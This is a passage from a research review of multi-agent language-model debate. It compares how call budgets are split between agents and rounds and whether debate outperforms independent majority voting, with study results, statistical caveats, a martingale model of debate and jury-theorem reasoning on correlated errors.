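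The 4 × 2 debate scored highest of the twelve, so it beat 2 × 4, which uses the same eight calls. In *MADIAVE*, 2 × 4 beat 4 × 2 by 1.68 points. The trends also suggest that 3 × 2 beat 2 × 3 at six calls, since adding a third agent to the 2 × 2 debate raised its score and adding a third round lowered it.

Each score has a margin of error of about three points (a 95% interval). The best debate's lead of 5.7 points over a single answer is too large to be chance, but its lead of 1.3 points over the vote is only 13 questions. Picking the best of twelve debates also favours one that got lucky. Wunderlich and colleagues argue that the overall pattern is more reliable than any single score, because similar splits gave similar results. This is a reasonable defence of their advice to add agents before rounds, but it is weaker evidence for the drop after four agents, which rests on at most two splits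 with five agents.

Extra rounds sometimes raised accuracy when the test was repeated on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and on MMLU-Pro with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so they don't always harm two-agent debates. Still, the best debate in each test had only two rounds. The choice of model affected accuracy far more than how the budget was split between agents and rounds. No method raised the 8B model above 53%, over 11 points below a single answer from the 70B model.

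Wunderlich and colleagues suspect that extra rounds do little because the agents keep all earlier exchanges in their prompts, which grow longer each round. Extra layers did less harm in their tests of mixture-of-agents, a related method covered in a later section, in which agents read only the previous layer's answers.

### Two to six agents on mathematics

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also concluded that more agents generally help and that more rounds do not. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts images, on MathVista, which asks mathematical questions about pictures. Every debate in the table below had two rounds.

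| Agents | Calls | MATH | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 53.4% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 6 | 55.8% | 67.8% |
| 4 | 8 | 53.4% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 10 | 57.0% | 66.4% |
| 6 | 12 | 56.6% | 70.2% |

Going from two agents to six added 3.2 points on MATH and 3.6 on MathVista. Each task had 500 questions, so that is 16 and 18 more correct answers. A single score on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.1 to 2.2 points, and by Wang's rule of thumb from the previous section, the difference between two scores has about the same error. Both gains are less than two standard errors, so either could be due to chance.

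Scores also don't rise steadily from two agents to six. Four agents did no better than two on MATH, and five did slightly worse than two on MathVista. A straight line fitted to all five scores rises by about 0.8 points per agent on MATH and 0.6 on MathVista, with a standard error of about 0.5 in each case. Upward trends on two tasks are weak evidence that more agents help, and aren't enough to support the general conclusion that Li and colleagues draw.

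Even if the gain were real, it wouldn't show how to split a fixed budget, because six agents made three times as many calls as two agents. On MATH, a five-agent debate scored 57.0%, while a vote among five independent answers scored 56.8% with half as many calls.

When Li and colleagues added rounds instead of agents, accuracy fluctuated without improving overall, and on MATH it fell slightly after the first few rounds. They think agents that can't reliably recognise the truth mostly just change their opinions, correcting some errors and introducing others.

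They also examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions, which more discussion would probably not have fixed. In another 17, a correct answer came up during the debate but didn't become the final answer.

### Up to ten agents or ten rounds

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested up to ten agents or ten rounds. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The agents were copies of Llama 3, another Meta model from 2024. The researchers varied the number of rounds from one to ten with three agents, then the number of agents from one to ten with three rounds. They ran the 330 questions three times.

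Accuracy rose slightly with more agents and fell slightly with more rounds. Both trends come from straight lines fitted to scattered results, and the line for rounds doesn't capture an abrupt jump in accuracy at the tenth round. The paper shows the scores only in charts.

The design allows a comparison at nearly equal budgets that the paper does not discuss. Six agents debating for three rounds produce 18 messages, as do three agents debating for six rounds, and the totals also match if six is replaced by any other number up to ten. If accuracy rises with agents and falls with rounds, the larger team should do better in most of these pairs. Larger teams do use somewhat more calls, because each agent makes further calls to state its final answer and cast its vote.

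These debates also differed from the standard protocol. Each agent played an expert the model had invented for the question, and the agents spoke in turn, so only the first speaker answered independently. Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that the others often made small improvements to the first answer instead of offering their own.

Accuracy on StrategyQA rose by about three points on average when every agent had to write its own first draft. It rose by about seven points in another version, close to the standard protocol, where the agents drafted independently, answered at the same time and saw only the solutions from the previous round. Adding agents or rounds might therefore have a different effect in a standard debate.

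The researchers also tested whether agents could improve the group's final answer by either accepting it or proposing a new one. The agents rejected 75% of the wrong answers planted by the researchers, so they could often recognise an error. But challenging the group's own answers did not improve them, and on StrategyQA and a reading-comprehension task, it made the answer worse in about 3% of cases.

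### A fourth agent on logic puzzles

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) found a clearer benefit from a larger team, but they compared only three agents with four. Their puzzles involve knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. The agents must work out each character's role from what the characters say. The main team combined three small models from 2025: GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen Turbo.

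Wu and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, on 745 observations. The outcome was the share of roles that the group identified correctly:

| Change | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One more agent | +6.6 points | 1.4 points |
| One more pass through the puzzle | +1.9 points | 1.5 points |

The effect of team size is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the fourth agent was also the strongest model, so the estimate reflects both a larger team and a stronger one. The researchers conclude that team size had a limited influence and that most of the differences came from the strength of the models.

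The effect of an extra pass is not statistically significant. It could plausibly be anywhere from a one-point loss to a five-point gain, so the test doesn't show that longer debates are useless.

A pass is also much longer than a round in the other tests. The agents first propose a role for every character, then discuss the characters one at a time. After each discussion, every agent reconsiders its answer. On a puzzle with four characters, one pass contains four exchanges and two passes contain eight. The comparison therefore does not show whether to stop after a single exchange.

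If each of these steps takes one call, three agents make about 30 calls on a four-character puzzle. A fourth agent raises this to 40, and a second pass raises it to 54. The extra agent would then add fewer calls than the second pass. It also has the larger estimated effect, but its strength may account for much of that effect.

Debate itself appeared to help far more here than in the other tests. The share of puzzles the group solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters, and from 3% to 36% with eight. Some of this gain may come from going through the characters one by one, which the researchers did not test with a single agent.

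### How much comes from the first exchange

Ferreira and colleagues measured the effect of each additional round most directly. They formed ten teams of three different small models, ranging from all strong to all weak, and gave each team 100 problems per task. They ran a separate debate for each number of rounds.

| Task | 1 round (3 calls) | 2 rounds (6 calls) | 3 rounds (9 calls) | 4 rounds (12 calls) | 5 rounds (15 calls) |
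|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 93.5% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| School mathematics | 91.7% | 93.2% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Exam questions | 74.1% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.0% | 75.6% |
| Commonsense questions | 79.2% | 81.0% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 78.6% |
| Average | 84.6% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

The first exchange raised the average by 2.6 points. After that, the average stayed within 0.3 points of its two-round level. Longer debates did no better despite using more calls, which is good evidence that the later rounds were not worth running for these teams.

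Accuracy on school mathematics rose slightly with every round, while accuracy on commonsense questions peaked at two rounds and ended 0.6 points below the first vote. The all-weak team gained most from the first exchange, going from 61.5% to 74.2%, and then lost some of that gain. These late declines are uncertain because the researchers tested each result for statistical significance only against the first vote, not against the second round.

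The first exchange probably helps so much because it can overturn a wrong majority. The mixed teams corrected 63.7% of the wrong majorities from round 1, compared with 42.9% for teams made of copies of one model.

### A case for four rounds

Two rounds are not always enough. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran a pilot for *When Order Matters* on 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a particularly difficult part of the GPQA science test. They averaged the results over ten teams, each with two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. Most of the improvement came between rounds 1 and 4, and further rounds added little, so they used four rounds, or twelve calls, in their main experiments.

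The agents spoke in turn and could read everything said before them, so most had already read another agent's answer in round 1. The teams still kept improving for three more rounds, which makes the pilot a stronger counterexample to stopping at two rounds than the number of rounds alone suggests. The result resembles Du and colleagues' early arithmetic test, where accuracy levelled off at about four rounds.

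But the pilot used only 50 questions, so a single team's score has a standard error of about seven points. Averaging over ten teams reduces the variation between runs, but all the teams answered the same questions, so an unusual set would affect every team's score.

The makeup of the teams may explain why they needed more time. A stronger agent that is right has to persuade two weaker ones, and it is at a disadvantage if they speak first. In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues compared both speaking orders on four benchmarks. Even after four rounds, accuracy averaged 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. This 2.3-point difference is about as large as the gain from the first exchange in Ferreira and colleagues' test. Speaking order may therefore explain part of the results of any study whose agents speak in turn, including Kaesberg and colleagues'.

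### Problem drift

One explanation for falling accuracy in long debates is problem drift, in which agents gradually move away from the question. The term comes from Becker and colleagues' *Stay Focused* (2025). Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that agents who already agree may keep discussing the same result for several rounds until they stray from the task. An agent can also pick up a small misreading from one round and build on it in the next, because each reply responds to the latest messages.

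Wunderlich and colleagues suspect a different cause from drift, the growing transcript. In Kaesberg and colleagues' debates, each agent's prompt included messages from only the last two rounds, so it stopped growing early. Accuracy still tended to fall with more rounds, which makes transcript length an unlikely cause in that test. Drift remains possible, and the short memory might make it worse because agents lose the earlier reasoning.

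None of these tests measured how much drift lowers accuracy. Li and colleagues reviewed 100 failed debates and attributed only 18 to either a discussion that deteriorated through repetition or changes in format, or a correct agent giving in to a wrong majority. But the debates in their main experiments lasted only two or three rounds, which left little time for drift.

The evidence that extra rounds do harm is also less independent than it looks, because the studies by Wunderlich and colleagues, Kaesberg and colleagues, and Becker and colleagues share several authors at the University of Göttingen. Ferreira and colleagues, who work elsewhere, found mostly flat results, with a decline on one task.

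### Newer reasoning models

Most of these results come from models without the long internal reasoning that is now common. Wunderlich and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that reasoning models might change the best split. Xu and colleagues included Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the stronger agent in half of their teams, but they told every agent to explain its answers very briefly.

Ferreira and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3.5, a recent open family of reasoning models. The table compares a single answer from each model with a 3 × 3 debate between copies of it, with results averaged over the four tasks above.

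| Model | One answer | 3 × 3 debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.3% | 93.5% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.0% | 94.5% | 1.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 94.0% | 94.3% | 0.3 points |

Each task has only 100 problems, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the larger models clearly had little room to improve. All three answered every arithmetic problem correctly without debate. On GPQA Diamond, where scores could rise further, the same kind of debate raised the average of all 23 models in the study from 49.1% to 54.3%. Testing how the strongest current models should split calls between agents and rounds would require questions they still often get wrong.

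### Why the product test came out differently

Part of the disagreement with *MADIAVE* comes from different call budgets. When Li and colleagues added agents, the number of calls rose from 4 to 12, while Huang and Caragea kept the number of calls equal in their main comparisons. A larger team can beat a smaller one over the same number of rounds and still be a poor use of the calls.

Unequal budgets can't explain all of the results. In *MADIAVE*, larger teams also did worse than two agents when both ran for two rounds, even though the larger teams had more calls. Wunderlich and colleagues found that larger teams did better, up to four agents.

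The difference in task seems to matter more. In Wunderlich and colleagues' test, a vote among ten independent answers raised accuracy from 64.3% to 68.7%, which removed about 12% of the errors. On product attributes, a ten-answer vote removed only about 7% of GPT-4o's errors, so extra agents probably had less to add. The two tests had no model in common, though, so it's impossible to tell how much of this gap comes from the questions rather than the models.

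Voting rules also affect the comparison, especially for two agents, because they have no majority whenever they disagree. Kaesberg and colleagues' agents debate for another round after a tie and vote again. Xu and colleagues count an answer without a majority as wrong, which rarely matters with three agents but would lower a two-agent team's score. Picking one of the two answers instead would favour small teams more. Huang and Caragea's rule is unknown, so their two-agent scores could be higher or lower under another study's rule.

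Chance may account for the rest. Two of the three leads for two agents in *MADIAVE* could easily be due to chance, and Wunderlich and colleagues' scores each have a margin of error of three points. The results of both tests support stopping after two rounds, at least with two agents.

The table below compares the six tests in this section. "Equal calls" shows whether a test included different splits with the same number of calls.

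| Test | Models and task | Questions | Effect of more agents | Effect of more rounds | Equal calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, exam questions | 1,000 | Up to four agents, accuracy rises; lower with five | Lower with two agents, flat with more | Yes, for some splits |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mathematics | 500 per task | Slightly higher from two to six, possibly by chance | Flat | Not in the test of team size |
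| Kaesberg and colleagues | Llama 3, yes-or-no reasoning questions | 330, three runs | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | Nearly |
| Wu and colleagues | Small models from 2025, logic puzzles | 745 observations | Higher with a fourth, stronger agent | No clear effect | No |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Ten mixed teams of small models, four tasks | 100 per task | Not part of the rounds test | Higher in round 2, then flat | No |
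| Xu and colleagues | Ten teams of one stronger and two weaker agents, science questions | 50 | Not part of the pilot | Higher until round 4, then flat | No |

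## Does debate beat independent voting on the same budget?

Debate usually does not beat independent voting on the same budget. In the largest test with equal calls, the two methods scored within about two points of each other on most tasks, and voting was slightly ahead on average. Debate has scored higher in some comparisons, but often by margins that could be due to chance.

A mathematical model offers an explanation for why debate may not beat independent voting. If agents give the same weight to every answer they read, exchanging answers pulls them toward wrong answers as strongly as toward right ones. Debate can do better than voting only if something makes agents favour right answers, such as an ability to recognise better arguments.

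### Nine votes against three debaters

The comparison by Ferreira and colleagues gave these average scores for their 23 small models, with 100 problems per task.

| Task | One answer | 3 × 3 debate | 9 × 1 vote | Lead of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | +0.9 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | +0.2 points |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | −0.3 points |
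| Commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | −2.3 points |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% | −0.4 points |

The gap between debate and independent voting is too large to be explained by chance only on commonsense questions. Both methods beat a single answer by about four points on average, so the gain did not depend on debate.

Harder questions didn't help debate, as voting led by 2.0 points on MMLU-Pro. Part of that gap may come from a fault in the test. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 78% alone and 53% in debate, a drop that looks like the context-window problem described earlier. Without that model, voting leads by about 1.3 points.

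Teams of different models might be expected to gain more from talking, since each model knows different things. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by comparing each mixed team with a vote among the same models, in the same proportions and with the same number of calls:

| Team | Teams tested | Calls | Debate | Vote | Lead of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | 80 | 9 | 88.4% | 89.4% | −1.04 points |
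| Two models, the stronger one twice | 15 | 9 | 83.0% | 85.7% | −2.68 points |
| Two models, the weaker one twice | 15 | 9 | 79.8% | 81.4% | −1.63 points |
| Four models, the strongest one twice | 20 | 15 | 91.9% | 91.8% | +0.04 points |
| Four models, the weakest one twice | 20 | 15 | 90.5% | 90.0% | +0.56 points |

For the 80 three-model teams, debate was probably slightly worse than voting, with a 95% interval of −1.61 to −0.52 points for the difference. In a repeat with new problems, debate scored 0.93 points lower than voting. The typical difference was zero, though, and debate won 83 of the 320 comparisons between a team and its vote. Giving more accurate models more weight in the vote increased its lead to 1.35 points.

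Some weak teams did much better by debating than their best member did alone, with gains of at least ten points in 19 cases and an average gain of 13.5 points across those cases. Voting beat the best member by 16.4 points in the same 19 cases, even though they were chosen because debate had done well in them. The benefit came from combining several models and didn't require discussion.

Debate beat the same team's independent vote in two cases: by 2.8 points on exam questions for four-model teams with the weakest model doubled, and by 0.44 points across the four tasks for teams of three strong models. Both intervals exclude zero. But the first result is one of 20 combinations of team type and task, and about one in 20 such intervals would exclude zero by chance even if debate made no difference.

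### Results from other benchmarks

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models from 2024, using about six calls per question. Each debate method did significantly better than a single answer from a model told to think step by step in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

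With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, independent voting beat standard debate by 0.7 to 7.4 points on six of the seven benchmarks where voting was possible. On the seventh, competition mathematics, debate won by 1.4 points.

Differences in the prompts may explain part of this. Every voter was told to think step by step, an instruction that raised the accuracy of a single answer on MMLU from 65.3% to 80.7%. Zhang and colleagues ran each debate method with its original prompts, which may not all have encouraged reasoning as effectively. The comparison by Ferreira and colleagues is better evidence on this point because the two methods it compared differed in fewer ways.

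In experiments by Choi and colleagues, voting did better than debate and used far fewer calls. The table shows averages over seven tasks for two small models from 2024.

| Method | Calls | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote, 5 × 1 | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, 5 × 3 | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 5 × 4 | 20 | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 × 6 | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

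Arithmetic strongly affects these averages. Qwen's vote got 99% of the sums right, while its 5 × 3 debate got only 76%. Without arithmetic, Qwen's debate and vote are practically tied, at 73.4% and 73.2%, while Llama's vote still leads its debate by 2.5 points. Even a tie favors voting here, because debate used three times as many calls.

The method used to extract final answers can change whether debate or voting scores higher. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers to school mathematics problems with the method from Du and colleagues' original debate study, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told agents to put the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. The older method had marked many correct answers wrong, which lowered voting's score more than debate's. This could explain some of debate's early lead over voting, although nobody has rescored the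 original experiments.

### Why an exchange can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also built a model of debate that predicts this pattern. Each agent's belief is a set of weights on the possible answers. An agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one gives the right answer 3/5 of the time. After reading a round of answers, including its own, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each time that answer appeared.

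Suppose three such agents debate a question with two possible answers. If two of their first answers are right, each agent's weights become 5 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, and its belief in the right answer rises to 62.5%. If only one is right, the weights become 4 and 4, and the belief falls to 50%. All four possibilities are below.

| Right answers in round 1 | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
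|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%, the belief the agents started with. Good first rounds are more common than bad ones, but bad ones lower the belief by more than good ones raise it.

The same thing happens with any starting weights. Let *p* be an agent's belief in the right answer and *A* its total weight, so the weight on the right answer is p × A. The agent reads *n* answers, and each is right with probability p, so it expects to add n × p to that weight. Its total weight grows to A + n. The expected new belief is:

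(p × A + n × p) / (A + n) = p

A quantity like this is a martingale, meaning that it changes at random but its expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Individual debates can help or hurt, but across many questions the average agent in this model does not improve.

The theorem concerns the accuracy of a single agent, so it leaves open how well a vote among the agents does after they debate. In the example, this can be worked out directly:

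| Calls | Debate between three agents | Independent vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.8% (no exchange yet) | 64.8% |
| 6 | 64.2% | 68.3% |
| 9 | 63.9% | 73.3% |

The vote after a debate gets slightly worse with each exchange because the agents have read the same answers and now tend to be right or wrong together. Independent voters keep bringing new answers, and their vote improves. (The six-call vote assumes that the system breaks ties at random.)

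The example overstates the benefit of voting in two ways. Real agents often make the same mistakes even when they don't communicate, so extra votes add less than they do here. Voting also helps only if the right answer is the one agents are most likely to give. If each agent had a 40% chance of being right instead of 60%, a majority vote of nine agents would be right only 27% of the time, and debate would reduce accuracy less than voting would.

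### How well the model fits

Choi and colleagues checked the prediction on formal logic questions by running the same debate round five times from the same point. Average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points, and usually by about one, which fits the model well.

They also plotted the agents' average accuracy over five rounds and found nearly flat lines. But these lines seem to start after the first exchange, which mattered most in other tests. On arithmetic, a single answer from Qwen was right 81.4% of the time, while the average debater in the first plotted round was right only 54.0% of the time. The two figures should match if the plot began with the independent answers. Accuracy on formal logic declined from 49.4% in the first plotted round to 40.5% in the last. On medicine and commonsense tasks, it hardly changed.

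Ferreira and colleagues found instead that the average debater improved. Agents changed from wrong to right on 7.6% of agent–problem pairs and from right to wrong on 4.0%.

The agents could have made that improvement without judging the arguments well. An agent that only copied the most common answer would also improve, on average, whenever the majority is usually right, and a vote already captures that benefit. This is one way debate can correct nearly twice as many answers as it spoils and still not beat the vote.

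The claim that debate is exactly neutral is therefore too strong for real agents. The model is more useful as a starting point, because it shows which assumptions must fail for debate to help.

### What tips an exchange toward the right answer

In the model, an answer adds the same weight whether it comes from a careful proof or a guess. If agents instead recognise good reasoning often enough for right answers to add a weight of 2 and wrong answers a weight of 1, one exchange in the three-agent example raises the average belief from 60% to 66%. The vote after that exchange is right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.3% for six independent votes.

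Debate now beats independent voting with the same six calls. The two methods tie when a right answer carries about one and a half times the weight of a wrong one. A slight preference for good reasoning isn't enough, because debate has to improve accuracy more than three extra independent votes would.

Choi and colleagues estimated how much debate could improve by using the answer key to stop agents from changing correct answers. After five exchanges, Qwen's average rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, six points above the 76.9% for a simple vote. Real systems have no answer key, so the researchers also tried using the majority answer instead. Agents either kept an answer that matched the majority or adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. With two exchanges, these changes raised debate from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still just below the vote. Steering agents toward the majority seems to add little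 beyond what voting already offers.

Confidence can also break the balance. In the model, an agent with a larger total weight holds its belief more firmly, because each new answer makes less difference. Suppose an expert that is right 90% of the time debates with a novice that is right 50% of the time. After one exchange, their expected beliefs in the right answer are:

| Total weights | Expert | Novice | Average |
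|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Equal: 2 and 2 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Expert firmer: 18 and 2 | 88% | 60% | 74% |
| Novice firmer: 2 and 18 | 80% | 52% | 66% |

If two agents are equally easy to persuade, debate leaves their average unchanged even when one knows more, because the novice gains exactly what the expert loses. Choi and colleagues prove a general form of this for groups in which everyone reads everyone else. The average rises when the agent that knows more is harder to persuade, and falls when the novice is. Weighting answers by confidence therefore helps only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that more confident answers are right more often.

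A model's confidence does give some indication of whether its answer is right. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, measured confidence as the lowest probability a model gave to any token in its final answer. On competition mathematics, answers were right 85.5% of the time when this probability was at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when it was below 0.50. Knowing the confidence would help an agent decide which of two replies to trust, although about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong.

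An agent can also know more because it has read something the others haven't. Copies of one model with the same prompt lack this advantage. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat played a skeptic, an advocate and an expert, and debated whether a set of evidence supported a claim. The paper notes that when all agents see the same evidence, discussion "cannot reveal a source that no agent received". An agent can still notice a passage that another overlooked.

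### A theorem in favour of debate

Hu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using a different model, which Yoa and colleagues compare with the martingale result. In Hu's model, each reply is evidence about a hidden concept, such as the correct way to read the question. An agent starts with a probability for each concept. For every reply it reads, it multiplies that probability by how likely the reply would be if the concept were true.

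The question about buying pens shows the difference. An agent thinks it equally likely that the 7 pens already in the cupboard should or should not be subtracted. One reply quotes the sentence about the cupboard, which is ten times as likely under the right reading. Two careless replies ignore the cupboard, and each is twice as likely under the wrong reading. The odds in favour of the right reading are now 10 to 2 × 2, or 2.5 to 1, so the agent gives it a probability of 71%. In the model by Choi and colleagues, the same replies would count two to one against the right answer.

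Hu and colleagues assume that at least one first reply, which they call a correct seed, fits the true concept better than any other concept, and that the replies are independent once the concept is known. They prove that the group is then more likely to be right in the next round than it would be without a correct seed. Under some further conditions, the debate also beats a vote over the first answers.

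Neither result shows that debate beats voting on an equal budget. The first compares a group that has a good reply with a group that doesn't, rather than one round with the next. In the second, debate uses more calls than the vote, which covers only the answers from round 1. Three agents debating for three rounds make nine calls, so even if they beat a vote among three agents, they could still lose to a vote among nine.

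The formula also assumes that replies are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. If two agents misread a question for the same reason, the second reply adds little evidence, but the formula counts it in full. If each careless reply in the pens example were four times as likely under the wrong reading, the agent's belief in the right one would fall to 38%. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) likewise concludes from a similar formula that varied replies can strengthen a correct view, while correlated ones can entrench a shared mistake.

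The two theorems are compatible because one applies to agents that count answers and the other to agents that weigh arguments. Which description is more accurate depends on the model and the question, and has to be tested experimentally.

### Equal reasoning tokens

Tran and Kiela's test fixed the number of reasoning tokens instead of calls. Its questions required several linked facts, such as finding a person, then that person's employer, then the city where the employer is based. The averages below cover two question sets and four models.

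| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single agent | Debate | Independent answers, judge picks one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Debate beat the independent answers by 5.5 to 7 points at the two smallest token limits shown, but its lead disappeared at 10,000 tokens. Small budgets hurt the independent agents because each got only a share of the tokens. A judge model chose one of the answers, so the comparison does not test voting. A judge can pick an answer that most agents did not give, so a vote might have scored higher or lower.

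The single agent did at least as well as debate at every limit in the table. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Agents write their messages from the context they have, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than that context does. An ideal agent that reads the whole context can therefore do at least as well as one that reads only the messages.

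Real agents don't use their context perfectly, so a team can sometimes do better than a single agent. The researchers tested this by replacing parts of the context with random tokens. The single agent did better with 30% replaced, but a team that worked through the question in steps did clearly better with 70% replaced. They didn't repeat this test with debate.

Debate did beat a single agent on the harder set of questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study. At 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. But prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%. Most of debate's lead on that model may therefore come from getting it to think for longer, which a better prompt can also do.

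### When an exchange earns its calls

Debate has beaten voting in scattered cases. In an early study by Du and colleagues, debate led by four to seven points on about 100 questions per task. Wunderlich and colleagues' best debate beat their best vote by 1.3 points. In *MADIAVE*, debate and voting were practically tied at ten calls once the scores were corrected.

One of the better results for debate comes from Yoa and colleagues, who tested GPT-4.1 mini on 1,324 very hard mathematics problems. Three agents debating for two rounds scored 86.4%, while a vote among seven independent answers scored 84.7%. Debate led by about 22 problems, which is less than twice the standard error, and used 2.5 times as many tokens. On an easier set of 500 problems, the same kind of debate with Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.8%, below both the vote at 86.4% and a single answer at 80.0%.

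The theory predicts these mixed results if exchanges help on some questions and hurt on others. Yoa and colleagues therefore hold an exchange only when the model's confidence appears low. One agent, the leader, answers first, and that answer stands if its confidence is high. Otherwise, the leader consults the other agents one at a time, revising its answer after each, and stops as soon as its confidence is high.

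They give a lower limit for the accuracy this adds to a single answer:

share of uncertain questions × chance that a consulted agent is right × gain from reading a right reply

Consulting another agent raises overall accuracy by at least 3 points (0.2 × 0.5 × 30) if the leader is unsure about 20% of questions, the agent has a convincing correct reply for half of those, and reading that reply raises the leader's accuracy by 30 points. The formula also assumes that wrong replies do no harm on average. If agents give in to wrong answers, the gain can shrink or become a loss.

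On the 500 mathematics problems, this method scored 87.2% with Gemini, compared with 86.4% for the seven-answer vote, a difference of only four problems. However, it used about a fifth of the tokens. Its main benefit is that it avoids exchanges on questions the model can already answer.

The formula doesn't count the extra votes that the same calls could produce. On a fixed budget, an exchange is worthwhile if it corrects more final answers than it makes wrong, and if this net gain is larger than the gain from those votes. An exchange can't help when the agents already agree on the right answer, and when they all make the same mistake, it helps only if one of them detects it.

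Debate therefore works best when the first vote is split, at least one agent has the right answer, and the others can check its argument. A mathematical derivation is easier to check than a half-remembered fact. Debate also compares better with voting once extra votes stop helping. In Wunderlich and colleagues' test, twenty votes did no better than ten, so the last ten calls could be used for debate without making the vote less accurate.

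Agents can't vote on some tasks, such as writing a program or essay, because no two of them write the same thing. Ferreira and colleagues had agents write short biographies of computer scientists, then checked each claim against a reference article. Among the claims that could be checked, 55.6% were right after a debate, compared with 54.6% for a single agent and 64.6% for nine independent biographies. The last figure pools the claims from all nine biographies, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of one finished text. For open-ended work, a fair comparison is between debate and a method that selects or merges independent drafts using the same number of calls.

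## Why do extra agents bring so little new information?

Extra agents bring little new information because they tend to be wrong on the same questions. Copies of one model share many mistakes before they exchange any answers, and reading one another's answers makes their answers more alike. Thirty such agents can provide less information than two independent ones.

### The jury theorem and its weak point

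The argument for large teams dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem applies to a majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time.

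Voters' errors can be correlated even when the voters never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes such as shared evidence, concepts and distractions. Copies of a language model have the same training and usually the same prompt, so their votes aren't independent in Condorcet's sense.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 60% of questions are straightforward, and each agent gets them right 90% of the time. The other 40% contain a trap, and each agent gets them right 15% of the time. The average agent is right 60% of the time, as in Condorcet's case, but the votes turn out very differently:

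| Agents voting | Independent errors | Shared traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 60.8% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 60.6% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 60.2% |
| Very many | 100% | 60.0% |

Extra votes make the right answer more likely to win on straightforward questions and the wrong answer more likely to win on trap questions. Beyond three agents, the loss on trap questions slightly exceeds the gain on straightforward ones, so accuracy falls even when the agents don't debate.

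Dietrich and List (2004) proved a general version of this limit in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. When all jurors see the same evidence, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading as the jury grows, which is 60% in the example.

### Effective team size

The correlation ρ measures how strongly agents share errors. It is 0 if one agent's being right says nothing about another's, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If each agent is right with probability p, then:

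ρ = (probability that two agents are both right − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

In the example, two agents are both right 49.5% of the time, so ρ is (0.495 − 0.36) / 0.24, or 0.56.

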